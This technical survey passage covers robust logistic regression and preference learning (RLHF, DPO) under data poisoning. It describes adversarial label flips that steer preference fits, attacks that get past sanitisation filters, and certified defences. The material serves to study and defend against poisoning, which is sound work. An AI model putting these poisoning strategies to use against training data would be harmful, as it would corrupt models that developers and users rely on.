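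The user must know the covariance of the clean features, both to rescale them and to recognise excess variance. At ε = 1%, the filter tolerates an excess of about 0.046, so the bad points can sit together about 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. Their combined pull on the fit is at most 0.01 × 2.1 = 0.021. Without the covariance, the filter would have to tolerate a much larger excess, and the error would return to order √ε, as in the gradient methods.

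Pensia and colleagues obtain this weaker rate when they know the covariance only to within a factor of two. They also cite evidence that, for linear regression with unknown covariance, a broad class of fast algorithms needs about d² points (a million for 1,000 features) to do better than √ε. A user with a trusted set of unlabelled feature vectors could avoid the problem by estimating the covariance from them.

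Label-only corruption needs none of this, because there are no bad features to find and the loop uses the features only through β·x, never their covariance. Measuring a feature in grams instead of kilograms shrinks its fitted weight by a factor of a thousand, but the likelihoods stay the same and the loop discards the same points. The proof can therefore treat the features as already rescaled, even though the algorithm doesn't rescale them. Only the limit on the length of β changes with the units, and Awasthi and colleagues say slightly different arguments handle it.

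For general covariance Σ, however, the guarantee bounds ‖Σ^(1/2)(β̂ − β*)‖, the root-mean-square error in a clean point's log-odds. When this error is 0.15, the weight of a feature that is uncorrelated with the others and has standard deviation 0.1 can still be off by 1.5.

### Trimming clean data

The theorem also holds when the stated poisoning level is too high, because an adversary who may change 10% of the labels can also change none. The bound then depends on the stated level rather than the true one, and overstating the level does reduce accuracy.

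Iterative trimming can bias the fit even when there is no adversary. In a model with only an intercept, and clean data with 70% ones, the true log-odds are log(70/30), or 0.85. A user sets the poisoning level to 10% and starts the loop at an intercept of zero. All labels are then equally likely, and a random first selection gives a fit close to 0.85. A one now has a likelihood of 0.7 and a zero only 0.3, so the least likely 10% of the data are all zeros. The loop discards them and refits to 70 ones for every 20 zeros, which gives log(70/20), or 1.25. The next round selects the same points, so the loop stops. The estimated probability of a one has risen from 70% to 78%, and more data would not correct the error.

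The cause is general. Discarding unlikely labels makes the remaining ones look more predictable than they are, which also makes Pregibon's tapered estimator overconfident. Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, shows that the trimmed likelihood of clean data generally does not have its maximum at β*, whatever share the user trims. The bias usually makes the weights too large. Copas noticed in 1988 that resistant fits to binary data give larger weights than maximum likelihood, and concluded that these weights need shrinking.

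The next table shows the size of the effect for one normal feature with variance 1, a true slope of 1 and unlimited data. In the last column, an adversary has flipped 5% of the labels, choosing the most distant points whose labels agreed with the sign of the feature. The slopes are numerical solutions of the likelihood equations for the kept points.

| Stated level | Fitted slope, clean data | Fitted slope, 5% of labels flipped |
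|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trimming) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 2.5% | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 1.54 |

At a stated poisoning level ε of 5%, the error on clean data is 0.59, about four times ε log(1/ε). The theorem's constant must therefore be at least about 4, even for clean data.

Trimming at the right level works very well against the flips in the last column. But the adversary can instead flip labels that disagree with the sign of the feature, which makes the data look too predictable. If it does this to the most distant 5%, ordinary maximum likelihood gives a slope of 1.67. Trimming a further 5% removes more of the remaining unlikely labels and raises the slope to about 2.3. Without trimming, a label-only adversary can cause an error of at most 0.67 at this level, so trimming at the right level roughly doubles the worst-case error in this example.

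When labels are more predictable, trimming can remove all the overlap between ones and zeros. If the true slope is 5, only about 10.5% of clean labels disagree with the sign of the feature. Trimming 11% of the data discards all of them. The remaining labels are then perfectly separable, so the fitted slope grows until it reaches R, a value the user chose. According to Čížek, separation is why ordinary trimmed likelihood is not generally usable for yes-or-no data.

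Čížek instead proposes symmetric trimming, which ranks points by the likelihood of the less likely label at each x, whatever the recorded label, and discards those with the lowest values. These are the points where the model's predicted probabilities are closest to 0 or 1. The method treats right and wrong labels at the same x alike, as the Fisher-consistent classical estimators do, and its estimate converges to β* on clean data.

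This correction makes the estimates much noisier. In simulations with 100 clean points, of which the method kept 75, the mean squared error was 1.01, compared with 0.26 for maximum likelihood. Čížek then used the symmetric fit only to set weights for a second, weighted maximum likelihood fit. This reduced the error to 0.35 on clean data and kept it below 0.4 when 5% of the points were outliers, at either of two distances. Ordinary maximum likelihood had errors of 0.69 and 2.04 at those distances. Symmetric trimming has no bound like the one Awasthi and colleagues prove for the biased version.

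Overstating the poisoning level seems to do less harm when the goal is only to predict labels. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, ran a similar loop on a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. With 10% of the training labels systematically wrong, test accuracy was 92.4% when training on all the data, 92.7% when discarding 15% of it, and 90.6% when discarding 25%. With 40% of the labels wrong, discarding 55% of the data still raised accuracy from 66.7% to 79.8%. But accuracy would not show the bias in the table above, because that bias changes the size of the slope and not its sign.

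### When the stated level is too low

If the user states too low a poisoning level, some of the bad points stay in the fit. In the table, stating 2.5% when the adversary controls 5% removes the most extreme flipped labels but leaves more than half of all flipped labels in place, and the slope recovers only from 0.38 to 0.63. The theorem gives no bound in this case, although the limit on residuals still keeps the damage from flipped labels on clean features finite.

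When the adversary controls the features, the surviving bad points can be much more harmful, and the filter is the main protection. The filter also takes the stated poisoning level as an input, but it detects excess variance instead of removing a fixed number of points, so extreme outliers should still stand out if the stated level is somewhat too low. Groups of moderate outliers are more likely to pass the filter.

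Neykov and Müller show that protection can end abruptly when there is no filter. They fitted a logistic regression to nine groups of vaccination results, once by maximum likelihood and once by trimmed likelihood, which kept only the eight most likely groups. When they replaced one group with invented data showing 1,000 vaccinations and no successes, the maximum likelihood coefficients moved by 1.11 on average and the trimmed ones by 0.07. When they similarly corrupted a second group, the trimmed fit could discard only one of the two, and its coefficients moved by 0.67.

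## Corrupted labels only: random flips and preference data

Iterative trimming discards examples with unlikely labels, which biases the fit even on clean data. If labels are flipped at random at a known rate, a small change to the loss removes the bias from the flips without discarding any examples.

### Random flips at a known rate

Suppose each clean label y flips with probability q, regardless of the example's features, and let z be the label in the file. Some surveys introduce such flips on purpose. In randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, respondents give a false answer with a known probability, so no single answer reveals much about the person who gave it.

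Given y, the average of z is q + (1 − 2q)y. Subtracting q and dividing by 1 − 2q gives a corrected label,

ỹ = (z − q)/(1 − 2q),

whose average is exactly y. If q is 10%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.125 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.125.

The correction works because the log-likelihood of a point, log(1 − σ(β·x)) + y(β·x), is linear in the label. Replacing y by ỹ gives a loss whose average over the random flips equals the clean loss at every β. The second derivative does not depend on the label, so the new loss is still convex. This form of the loss comes from *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, by Zhou, Wu and Orabona. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) had already used an equivalent form.

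For example, if 70% of clean labels are ones and 10% of all labels are flipped at random, 66% of the resulting labels are ones. In a model with only an intercept, ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the probability of a one as 66%, while the corrected loss gives (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8, or 70%.

The correction makes the estimates less precise, because dividing by 1 − 2q also magnifies the random variation in the labels. To get the same standard errors as on clean data, the user needs at least 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many points, which is about 1.6 times as many at q = 10% and 25 times at q = 40%.

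Overstating q inflates the fitted slope and can leave the corrected loss with no minimum. On clean data with one normal feature of variance 1 and a true slope of 1, a stated q of 5% gives a slope of 1.17, and above 24% the corrected loss has no minimum. With a true slope of 5, the minimum disappears at 2.9%. This happens because the corrected value of a label lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so a point that agrees with the fit keeps lowering the loss as the weights grow. If too few points disagree, the fitted slope grows until it reaches whatever limit the user has set.

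Users who need only yes-or-no predictions may not need the correction. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random flips preserve the expected ranking of prediction rules. A rule that mislabels a fraction R of clean points disagrees with a fraction q + (1 − 2q)R of the recorded labels, which rises with R when q is below one half.

### Estimating the flip rate

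With random flips at rate q, the probability of a recorded 1 is q + (1 − 2q)σ(β*·x). As the log-odds become extreme, this curve levels off at q and 1 − q instead of approaching 0 and 1. Among points with log-odds above 5, fewer than 0.7% of clean labels are zeros, so if 5% of the recorded labels there are zeros, the flip rate must be close to 5%. The user can fit q together with β, although the negative log-likelihood is then no longer convex.

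This fails when the data contain no extreme log-odds. Near zero, the curve is almost a straight line whose slope depends only on (1 − 2q)β*, so a high flip rate looks the same as small weights. For example, if a single feature ranges from −1 to 1, a slope of 1 with no flips and a slope of 1.3 with 10% flips give probabilities that differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Telling them apart reliably would take hundreds of thousands of points. With only an intercept, the flip rate cannot be determined at all. If 66% of the recorded labels are 1, the clean share could be 66% with no flips or 70% with 10% flips.

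A clear plateau can also come from respondents who sometimes answer without reading the question, or from a flip rate that varies with the features. In the second case, a single q is the wrong correction.

Diochnos shows how to estimate an upper bound on a random flip rate from a separate set of examples, but assumes that clean labels follow a fixed rule, so that any disagreement with the right rule is a flip. In the logistic example with a slope of 1, about 32% of clean labels disagree with the sign of the feature by chance, and a method that counts disagreements would count them as flips. A stated rate of 32% is too high for the corrected loss, which no longer has a minimum once the stated rate reaches 24%.

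### When an adversary picks the labels

Random flips shrink the average product of label (±1) and features by the same factor, 1 − 2q, in every direction. An adversary can concentrate its flips on the points with the largest features. The table compares the two cases for the same normal feature with a true slope of 1 and unlimited data. As in the earlier example on trimming, the adversary flips labels that agree with the sign of the feature, starting with the points farthest from zero.

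| Labels altered | Slope from maximum likelihood | Slope from the corrected loss, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 5%, at random | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5%, chosen by the adversary | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The correction hardly helps against the adversary, even when it uses the true number of wrong labels. No other fixed rescaling would be reliable either, because the adversary can also choose flips that make the slope too large. The user also cannot infer the adversary's share from a plateau, because the adversary need not spread its changes evenly.

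### Preference learning as logistic regression

In preference learning for language models, the developer usually supplies the prompts and the pairs of answers, and many people supply the labels by picking the better answer in each pair. It is therefore natural to assume that only the labels are corrupted.

The usual model of these choices, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each answer a hidden score called its reward. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 0 is

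e^(r₁)/(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁)) = σ(r₁ − r₀).

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 therefore wins 73% of the time. Suppose the reward is linear, r = β*·φ, where φ is a known vector of features of the prompt and answer. The probability is then σ(β*·(φ₁ − φ₀)). This is a logistic regression without an intercept in which x is the difference between the two feature vectors, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels.

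Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits such a reward model and then trains the language model to give answers with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula for the best policy, or rule for choosing answers, when training rewards good answers but penalises distance from a starting model. With a penalty of strength τ, the reward of an answer is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

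In a log-linear policy, the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ·φ). The best policy has weights θ* and the starting model has weights θ₀. The prompt terms cancel again, so the comparisons follow a logistic regression with true parameter β* = τ(θ* − θ₀). To recover θ*, the user divides the estimate of β* by τ and adds θ₀. This divides the error by τ too, so at τ = 0.1 the error in the policy weights is ten times the error in the regression weights.

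Real language models learn their features during training, so the reduction describes them only roughly. It also assumes that everyone who labels the data has the same reward function.

### Maximum likelihood without a stated level

Zhou and colleagues prove their guarantees for an adversary who sees the whole sample and then sets up to εn labels as it likes. They assume that no feature vector is longer than 1 and that β* is no longer than a known bound B. Their estimator minimises the corrected loss over weights of length at most B. When no random flips protect the respondents' privacy, q is zero and this is ordinary constrained maximum likelihood. The argument then has three steps:

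1. Each altered label changes the gradient of the average loss by x/n, a vector no longer than 1/n. Altering εn labels therefore changes the gradient by at most ε.
2. Every allowed β gives log-odds between −B and B, so σ(β·x)(1 − σ(β·x)) is at least γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)). If ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ], the feature covariance for features with mean zero, the loss has a curvature of at least γξ in every direction, apart from sampling error.
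3. As in robust gradient descent, dividing the gradient error by the curvature bounds the parameter error, here by ε/(γξ).

Adding the sampling error, they obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ and once n is at least 8 log(d/δ)/ξ,

‖β̂ − β*‖ ≤ C [ε/(γξ) + (1/(γξ)) √(log(1/δ)/n)].

The algorithm does not try to detect corrupted labels, so the user does not have to supply the poisoning level, though they do have to supply B. The poisoning level appears only in the bound, and the guarantee holds whatever the true level is. The protection comes entirely from the limit on the features.

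Zhou and colleagues point out that this rate improves on the ε log(1/ε) that Awasthi and colleagues proved for trimmed likelihood, and that it comes from a simpler estimator. The logarithm disappears because bounded features have no tails, but the other factors in the bound can be much larger than a logarithm.

### What the bound costs in numbers

The factor γ is about 0.20 at B = 1 and 0.007 at B = 5. For preference data, B must be twice the length of the reward weights, because the difference between two vectors of length 1 can have length 2, and rescaling the differences to length 1 doubles the weights. Reward weights of length 5 therefore require B = 10, where γ is 0.000045.

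The eigenvalue ξ cannot be large either. The eigenvalues of E[xxᵀ] add up to the average squared length of x, which is at most 1, so the smallest of the d eigenvalues is at most 1/d. The table gives ε/(γξ) at ε = 1% and ξ = 1/d, with unlimited data, when C can be 1. For comparison, an estimator that always returns zero has an error of at most B.

| Bound on the weights | 10 features | 100 features | Always returning zero |
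|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 0.51 | 5.1 | at most 1 |
| B = 5 | 15 | 150 | at most 5 |

Only one of these four bounds beats returning zero. With B = 5 and 10 features, the poisoning level would have to be below 0.33%.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on ε/ξ is optimal, and a simple example supports this. Suppose the data fall into ten equally common groups, each with its own indicator feature, so that ξ = 1/10. An adversary with ε = 1% can target a single group and alter 10% of its labels. Whether the true share of ones in that group is 40% or 60%, the adversary can make it look like 50%, so every estimator errs by at least 0.41 for one of the two shares. The guarantee at B = 1 is 0.51.

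The bound is more pessimistic when the features point in many directions. If x has length 1 and a uniformly random direction in 100 dimensions, the 1% of points that lie furthest along any one line have an average component of about 0.29 on it. Altering their labels then changes the gradient by 0.0029 instead of 0.01, and the bound falls from 5.1 to about 1.5. The bound still exceeds 1, partly because weights of length 1 give log-odds of only about 0.1 on such data, so the two labels are almost equally likely.

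A second theorem does without ξ. It bounds the root-mean-square error in the log-odds over the training points, leaving out a small regularisation term, by

C [√ε/γ + (1/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n)].

The corruption term does not grow with the number of features. At ε = 1% and B = 1, it is 0.51 before the constant, whether there are 10 features or 100.

For this measure of error, √ε is the right order. Suppose 1% of the points have a feature that no other point has, and an adversary with ε = 1% sets all their labels. The data then contain no information about that feature's weight. If the log-odds of these points are off by 1, the root-mean-square error over the whole sample is √0.01, or 0.1. For the quality of the final policy, Zhou and colleagues know of a lower bound of order ε rather than √ε, so their guarantee may be improvable.

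Choosing a policy from the estimate can again require a stated poisoning level. If the comparisons cover every direction well, RLHF can choose the answers with the highest estimated reward, and the loss in average reward is at most twice the parameter error. For patchier coverage, Zhou and colleagues use a pessimistic rule, which picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the error bound. This rule needs the size of the bound as an input, and the bound contains √ε/γ. DPO does not need this input, but its guarantee requires data that cover the answers of every policy in the class.

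### Privacy flips and adversarial changes together

If respondents' labels flip at random with probability q for privacy, an adversary who also changes some labels can do more damage by acting after the flips than before them. Altering a label before the flips changes its average corrected value by at most 1, while altering it afterwards changes the corrected value by 1/(1 − 2q), because the correction magnifies the adversary's changes along with the noise. The corruption terms in both of Zhou and colleagues' bounds then grow by the same factor, which is about 4 at q = 38%.

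They tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, on 1,697 synthetic comparisons between cautious and risky financial choices. Another model then judged the trained models' outputs against the starting model's. With 38% of labels flipped at random, corrected DPO beat the starting model 65.8% of the time and ordinary DPO 60.4%, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 3.0 points over five runs. When a further 10% of labels were corrupted, corrected DPO won 64.4% of the time if the corruption came before the random flips and 58.6% if it came after.

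This is weak evidence about adversaries, because the corrupt labels were chosen at random. The second order also left more wrong labels in the data, about 44% compared with 40%, which may explain the gap without any magnification.

### Other estimators for corrupted preferences

Chowdhury and colleagues assume random flips at a known rate q. Assuming good coverage as well, they bound the gap between the learned policy and the best one by order (1/(1 − 2q))√(d/n), which goes to zero as n grows. According to Zhou and colleagues, the rate without the coverage assumption is only n^(−1/4), and the newer analysis improves it to n^(−1/2) for the same estimator. The error vanishes only if the flips are random; under adversarial changes, the same estimator has the permanent error terms above.

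Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the adversary change features as well as labels. Their method robustly estimates the feature covariance, filters the features, and then runs trimmed maximum likelihood for a stated corruption level. They describe the error as ε^(1−o(1)). The full bound is proportional to ε e^(√log(1/ε)), which at ε = 1% is 0.086, only slightly below √ε = 0.1.

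Zhou and colleagues discovered that the original proof used an upper bound on the curvature of the loss where it needed a lower bound, so the result lacked a factor of 1/γ. A version dated July 2026 adds a factor of e^(2L), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors. This factor is 7.4 at L = 1 and about 22,000 at L = 5.

The repair still looks incomplete. The new proof assumes that all log-odds are at most L, which holds for weights of length 1, but the algorithm allows weights of length up to √(Hd), so the log-odds can reach L√(Hd). Here H is the number of steps in each recorded sequence of actions. The covariance estimator also needs a sample size that grows like a power of d^(log(1/ε)), but the theorem assumes only about d/ε² points.

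*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several interacting agents, each with its own preferences. The error is again ε^(1−o(1)) when the data cover every direction, and √ε under weaker coverage. Nika and colleagues take the logistic rate from Awasthi and colleagues, who treat the bound on the weights as a constant. In the multi-agent setting, the weights may have length √d at each step, but the printed bounds contain no counterpart of 1/γ.

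Another method adds a separate shift δᵢ to the log-odds of each comparison i and penalises the sum of the absolute shifts, so that most shifts stay at zero and the rest account for the wrong labels. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani and Manning, 2014) proposed this for logistic regression, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) applies it to preferences. The user chooses the penalty weight but does not have to specify a poisoning level.

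Bukharin and colleagues' theorem sets the penalty weight to 1/n. At that value every estimated shift is zero, because moving δᵢ away from zero lowers the average loss by less than 1/n per unit, while the penalty rises by 1/n per unit. The estimator is therefore ordinary constrained maximum likelihood and cannot identify any outliers, although Bukharin and colleagues say it can. Their bound on the squared error in the log-odds is of order s/n plus sampling error, where s is the number of corrupted labels. If s = εn, the corruption term in the bound on the root-mean-square error is of order √ε, as in Zhou and colleagues' second theorem. The bound goes to zero only if s grows more slowly than n.

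The version that Bukharin and colleagues run applies a penalty λ between 0 and 1 to each comparison separately, and it does change the fit. Solving for the best shift shows that the penalty caps each comparison's pull on the fit at λ, whereas ordinary maximum likelihood allows a pull of up to 1. Like Pregibon's tapered loss, the cap makes the fit overconfident on clean data. For example, if 70% of people prefer one answer to another and λ is 0.2, the fitted probability of that preference is 91%. The method beat standard training in three simulated robot tasks, and in dialogue and summarisation with the language model Llama 2. The simulated errors came from noisy or short-sighted labellers and from random flips, not from an adversary.

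*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies adversarial label flips in log-linear DPO. Flipping a given label always changes the gradient by the same vector, and the paper uses this to derive a lower bound on the number of flips any attacker needs to steer the fit to a chosen target. The bound is proportional to the length of the clean gradient at the target.

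The same team, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), bases a defence on this fact in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They rank the comparisons by the length of x, remove the K longest and fit the model to the rest. An attacker who changes only labels cannot influence this ranking. K is an upper bound on the number of flips, so the user must again specify a poisoning level.

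Yang and colleagues' bound holds for every possible set of K flips and makes no assumption about how people produced the clean labels. But it measures error as the distance from the model fitted to the full clean data, so removing good comparisons counts as error. Without a defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most τ/n times the combined length of the K longest vectors. The closed-form bound for the defended fit contains this quantity plus two further terms, so it is always larger. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantees do not rank the methods.

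The defence is easier to justify when the goal is to estimate β*. Removing points based only on their features leaves the logistic relation between features and labels intact, so a fit to the remaining clean comparisons still approaches β* in large samples. Each remaining flip can pull on the fit by at most the length of the longest remaining vector. If the 100 longest of 10,000 vectors are five times as long as the rest, removing them cuts the worst-case pull by a factor of about five, but also removes the curvature they contributed to the loss. If all vectors have similar lengths, the defence has almost no benefit. In experiments on three public preference datasets, removal helped most when the flips fell on the comparisons with the longest vectors.

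## Certificates that bound the damage for a given dataset

A certificate is a bound computed for one particular dataset, either on the loss an attacker could cause or on the number of changes a single prediction can withstand. Like Yang and colleagues' bound for preference data, which compares the poisoned fit with the clean fit, a certificate does not involve β*. It does not limit the parameter error, but it also does not require the labels to follow a logistic model.

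### The worst loss an attacker can cause

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a defender who deletes every point outside a permitted region F and fits a linear classifier to the rest. The attacker sees the n clean points and adds λn poisoned points, so the poisoning level is λ/(1 + λ).

The worst test loss over all attacks is hard to compute, so Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with the training loss on the clean data, which is reasonable if a limit on the weights prevents overfitting. They then add the loss on the poisoned points, which cannot lower the total because no loss is negative. They also assume that the clean points the filter deletes make little difference. The result is a game in which the attacker picks points in F to maximise the total loss and the defender picks β to minimise it.

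Letting the attacker move second can only help it, and its best reply to a fixed β is to put all its points at the single worst place in F. For every β, the worst loss is therefore at most

U(β) = average clean loss at β + λ · (largest loss at β of any point in F).

The attacker's budget enters only through λ. Since every β gives a valid bound, the remaining task is to find a β that makes U small:

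1. Find the permitted point with the largest loss under the current β, and add it to a list.
2. Compute U(β) and keep the lowest value so far.
3. Move β a step against the gradient of U, keeping its length within a fixed limit.
4. Repeat until the list has λn points.

The list is itself an attack, so the bound can't be lower than the total loss the list causes. For convex losses, the gap between the bound and that loss closes as λn grows.

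Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss of an SVM, max(0, 1 − y(β·x)) for labels of ±1. They note that the method also suits logistic regression, because both losses are largest where y(β·x) is smallest. But the bound can be useless when clean labels are noisy. Suppose there is one normal feature with variance 1, the true slope is 1, F contains every point between −3 and 3, and λ = 0.05. The clean logistic loss at the true slope is 0.60. The lowest value of U is 0.70, which is higher than the 0.69 loss of a model that gives every case a probability of 50%. Most of the increase from 0.60 to 0.70 is loss on the poisoned points, since the clean loss is only 0.63 at the slope that minimises U, about 0.4.

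### Filters that learn from poisoned data

The filter in the experiments deletes points that are too far from the centre of their labelled class, measured either in straight-line distance or along the line between the two class centres. The idealised version uses the true centres, while the realistic one estimates them from the poisoned data, so the attacker can influence F, the set of points the filter allows, as well as the fitted model.

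The table shows test errors at λ = 0.3, a poisoning level of 23%, for two image datasets with a clean error of about 1%. The certified figures are bounds on the hinge loss, and they also bound the error rate because a misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1.

| Dataset | True centres, worst attack found | True centres, certified bound | Estimated centres, worst attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
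| Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | at most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs or fish ("Dogfish") | at most 4% | 10% | 22% |

With estimated centres, the worst attack no longer puts all its points in one place, because each point also shifts the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues show that four distinct locations are enough. For a given division of the poisoned points among the four, they find the locations by convex optimisation. They search over the divisions at random, which can miss the maximum, so the result is strictly an estimate of the bound, not a certificate. On the digits, the estimate stays at or below 0.12 for poisoning levels up to 4.8%.

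Even filtering with the true centres does not protect every dataset. On 25,000 film reviews described by 89,527 word features, an attack at a poisoning level of 2.9% raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which let the attacker alter poisoned points without leaving F. Later attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) got past a broad range of filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours and training loss.

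The calculation needs the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for testing a defence at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean.

### Randomised smoothing against label flips

A certificate for a single prediction can avoid this problem. Suppose a prediction stays the same when any r or fewer of the recorded labels are changed, and the attacker altered at most r of them. Restoring the clean labels then takes at most r changes, so the clean labels would have given the same prediction.

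*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) obtains such certificates by adding noise to the training labels. The procedure flips each label independently with probability q, trains a linear classifier on the noisy labels, and predicts the label of a test point. The smoothed prediction is the label this procedure is most likely to output.

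An attacker who changes r labels shifts the distribution of noisy labels only slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q). If the winning label has a share p of the vote, the winner cannot change as long as

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

A 99.9% share of the vote certifies a prediction against 1 label flip at a noise level of q = 10% and against 34 flips at q = 40%. More noise also makes the vote closer, which reduces the number of flips that can be certified, so the user has to choose a q that balances the two effects.

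Applied directly, the method requires refitting the classifier for every possible set of flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using ridge-penalised least squares instead of logistic regression. The score of a test point is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. A Chernoff bound limits the probability that random flips push this sum across the threshold, so the certificate requires no sampling. Logistic regression scores cannot be written as such a sum because the fitted coefficients are not linear in the labels.

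On Dogfish, with 1,800 training images, the undefended model was in effect a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. An attacker could change the model's prediction on more than 99% of the test images with at most 23 flips per image, choosing different flips for each. The smoothed classifier with q = 0.0001 was provably correct on 81.3% of the test images against 23 flips. By the formula above, that guarantee requires the losing label's share of the vote to be below 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which no feasible amount of sampling could establish.

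The certificates cover a smaller share of the labels on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Half the test images were correctly classified and certified against at least 175 label flips, or 0.35% of the labels. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy on clean data. On the digits, one setting had 94.5% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network.

### Certified but possibly wrong

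For each prediction, these certificates give a number of poisoned labels that the prediction can tolerate, so the user does not have to specify one. They make no assumption about the distribution of the clean data, but the features must be trustworthy. Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend them for decisions about individuals, such as loans or parole, where a low average error does not help a person who is misjudged.

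A certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that always answers yes tolerates any number of label flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, which counts a test point only if its prediction is both certified and correct. The correct answer for a new loan applicant isn't known yet, so the certificate shows only that the attacker did not determine the decision. The certificate also covers only the yes-or-no answer, so the fitted probability could move from 51% to 99% without violating it.

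### Exact counts and voting

Smoothing is unnecessary when the score is linear in the labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) compute exactly how many label flips a prediction tolerates by sorting the training points' contributions to the score. Suppose five training points contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1 to a score of 1.0. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker should flip the labels with the largest contributions first. One flip lowers the score to 0.2, and a second lowers it to −0.4 and changes the prediction, so the prediction tolerates exactly one flip.

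The method covers ridge-penalised least squares and SVMs with a very strong penalty. Under such a penalty, an SVM gives every training point the same weight. With linear features, its weight vector then points in the same direction as the sum of the vectors yx, which is the estimator RoLR was built from. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used richer features, derived from a neural network, to certify some correct predictions on CIFAR-10 against up to 1,000 label flips (2% of the labels).

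Voting works with any classifier, including logistic regression. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts without using the labels, fits one model to each part and takes a majority vote. Each altered label therefore affects only one model. If 81 of 101 models vote yes, 30 altered labels can reduce the majority to 51 against 50 but cannot overturn it. Levine and Feizi report a median of 392 tolerated label flips on CIFAR-10, and a variant of the method also covers altered features. However, each model is trained on only a small part of the data. With 101 parts, the standard errors of each logistic regression are about ten times as large as for a single fit to all the data.

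Ridge-penalised logistic regression also has a certificate that doesn't require voting. Suppose the fit minimises the total logistic loss plus μ/2 times the squared length of β, and no feature vector is longer than D. The penalty contributes curvature μ, so by the argument that Zhou and colleagues use for preference data, flipping r labels moves β̂ by at most rD/μ. A prediction at x with fitted log-odds t therefore cannot change class if rD‖x‖/μ is less than |t|. If D and ‖x‖ are both 1 and the log-odds are 2, the certificate covers 19 flips at μ = 10 but only one at μ = 1. The bound is pessimistic because it ignores the curvature from the data. Increasing μ also shrinks the log-odds, so the number of flips covered doesn't rise in proportion to μ.

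### The cost of exact answers for linear classifiers

Exact answers require a lot of computation once the fit is not linear in the labels. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the attack, every gradient step of training and the final test in one optimisation problem. It uses the hinge loss, which is easy to express in such a problem. For a linear classifier with 100 training points and nine features, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the attacker was limited to fewer than six label flips. With higher limits, its bounds were valid but not exact.

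In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting training labels and gives a chosen test point the label the attacker wants. This number doesn't depend on the training procedure.

This number can be much larger than the number of flips that would change a logistic regression. For example, if a model has only an intercept and the data has 60 ones and 40 zeros, changing 11 ones to zeros makes logistic regression predict zero. But a classifier that always predicts zero fits every label only after all 60 ones have changed, so the number is 60. A lower bound on this number is therefore not a certificate for a logistic regression fitted to noisy labels.

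Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether the count is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every dataset. The proof encodes vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest nodes in a network that together touch every link. Each node and each link becomes a training point, and changing the label of a node's training point corresponds to picking that node.

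As printed, the proof works only for classifiers without an intercept. A classifier with a weight of 9 on every feature and an intercept of −10 fits all the original labels and gives the test point the desired label, so no labels need to be changed. Adding enough copies of a point with all features zero and the label +1 repairs the proof by ruling out negative intercepts.

The exact count is infeasible to compute for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, find the exact count for each part by integer programming, and add up the counts. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train an ordinary linear classifier, and count its errors on the original data.

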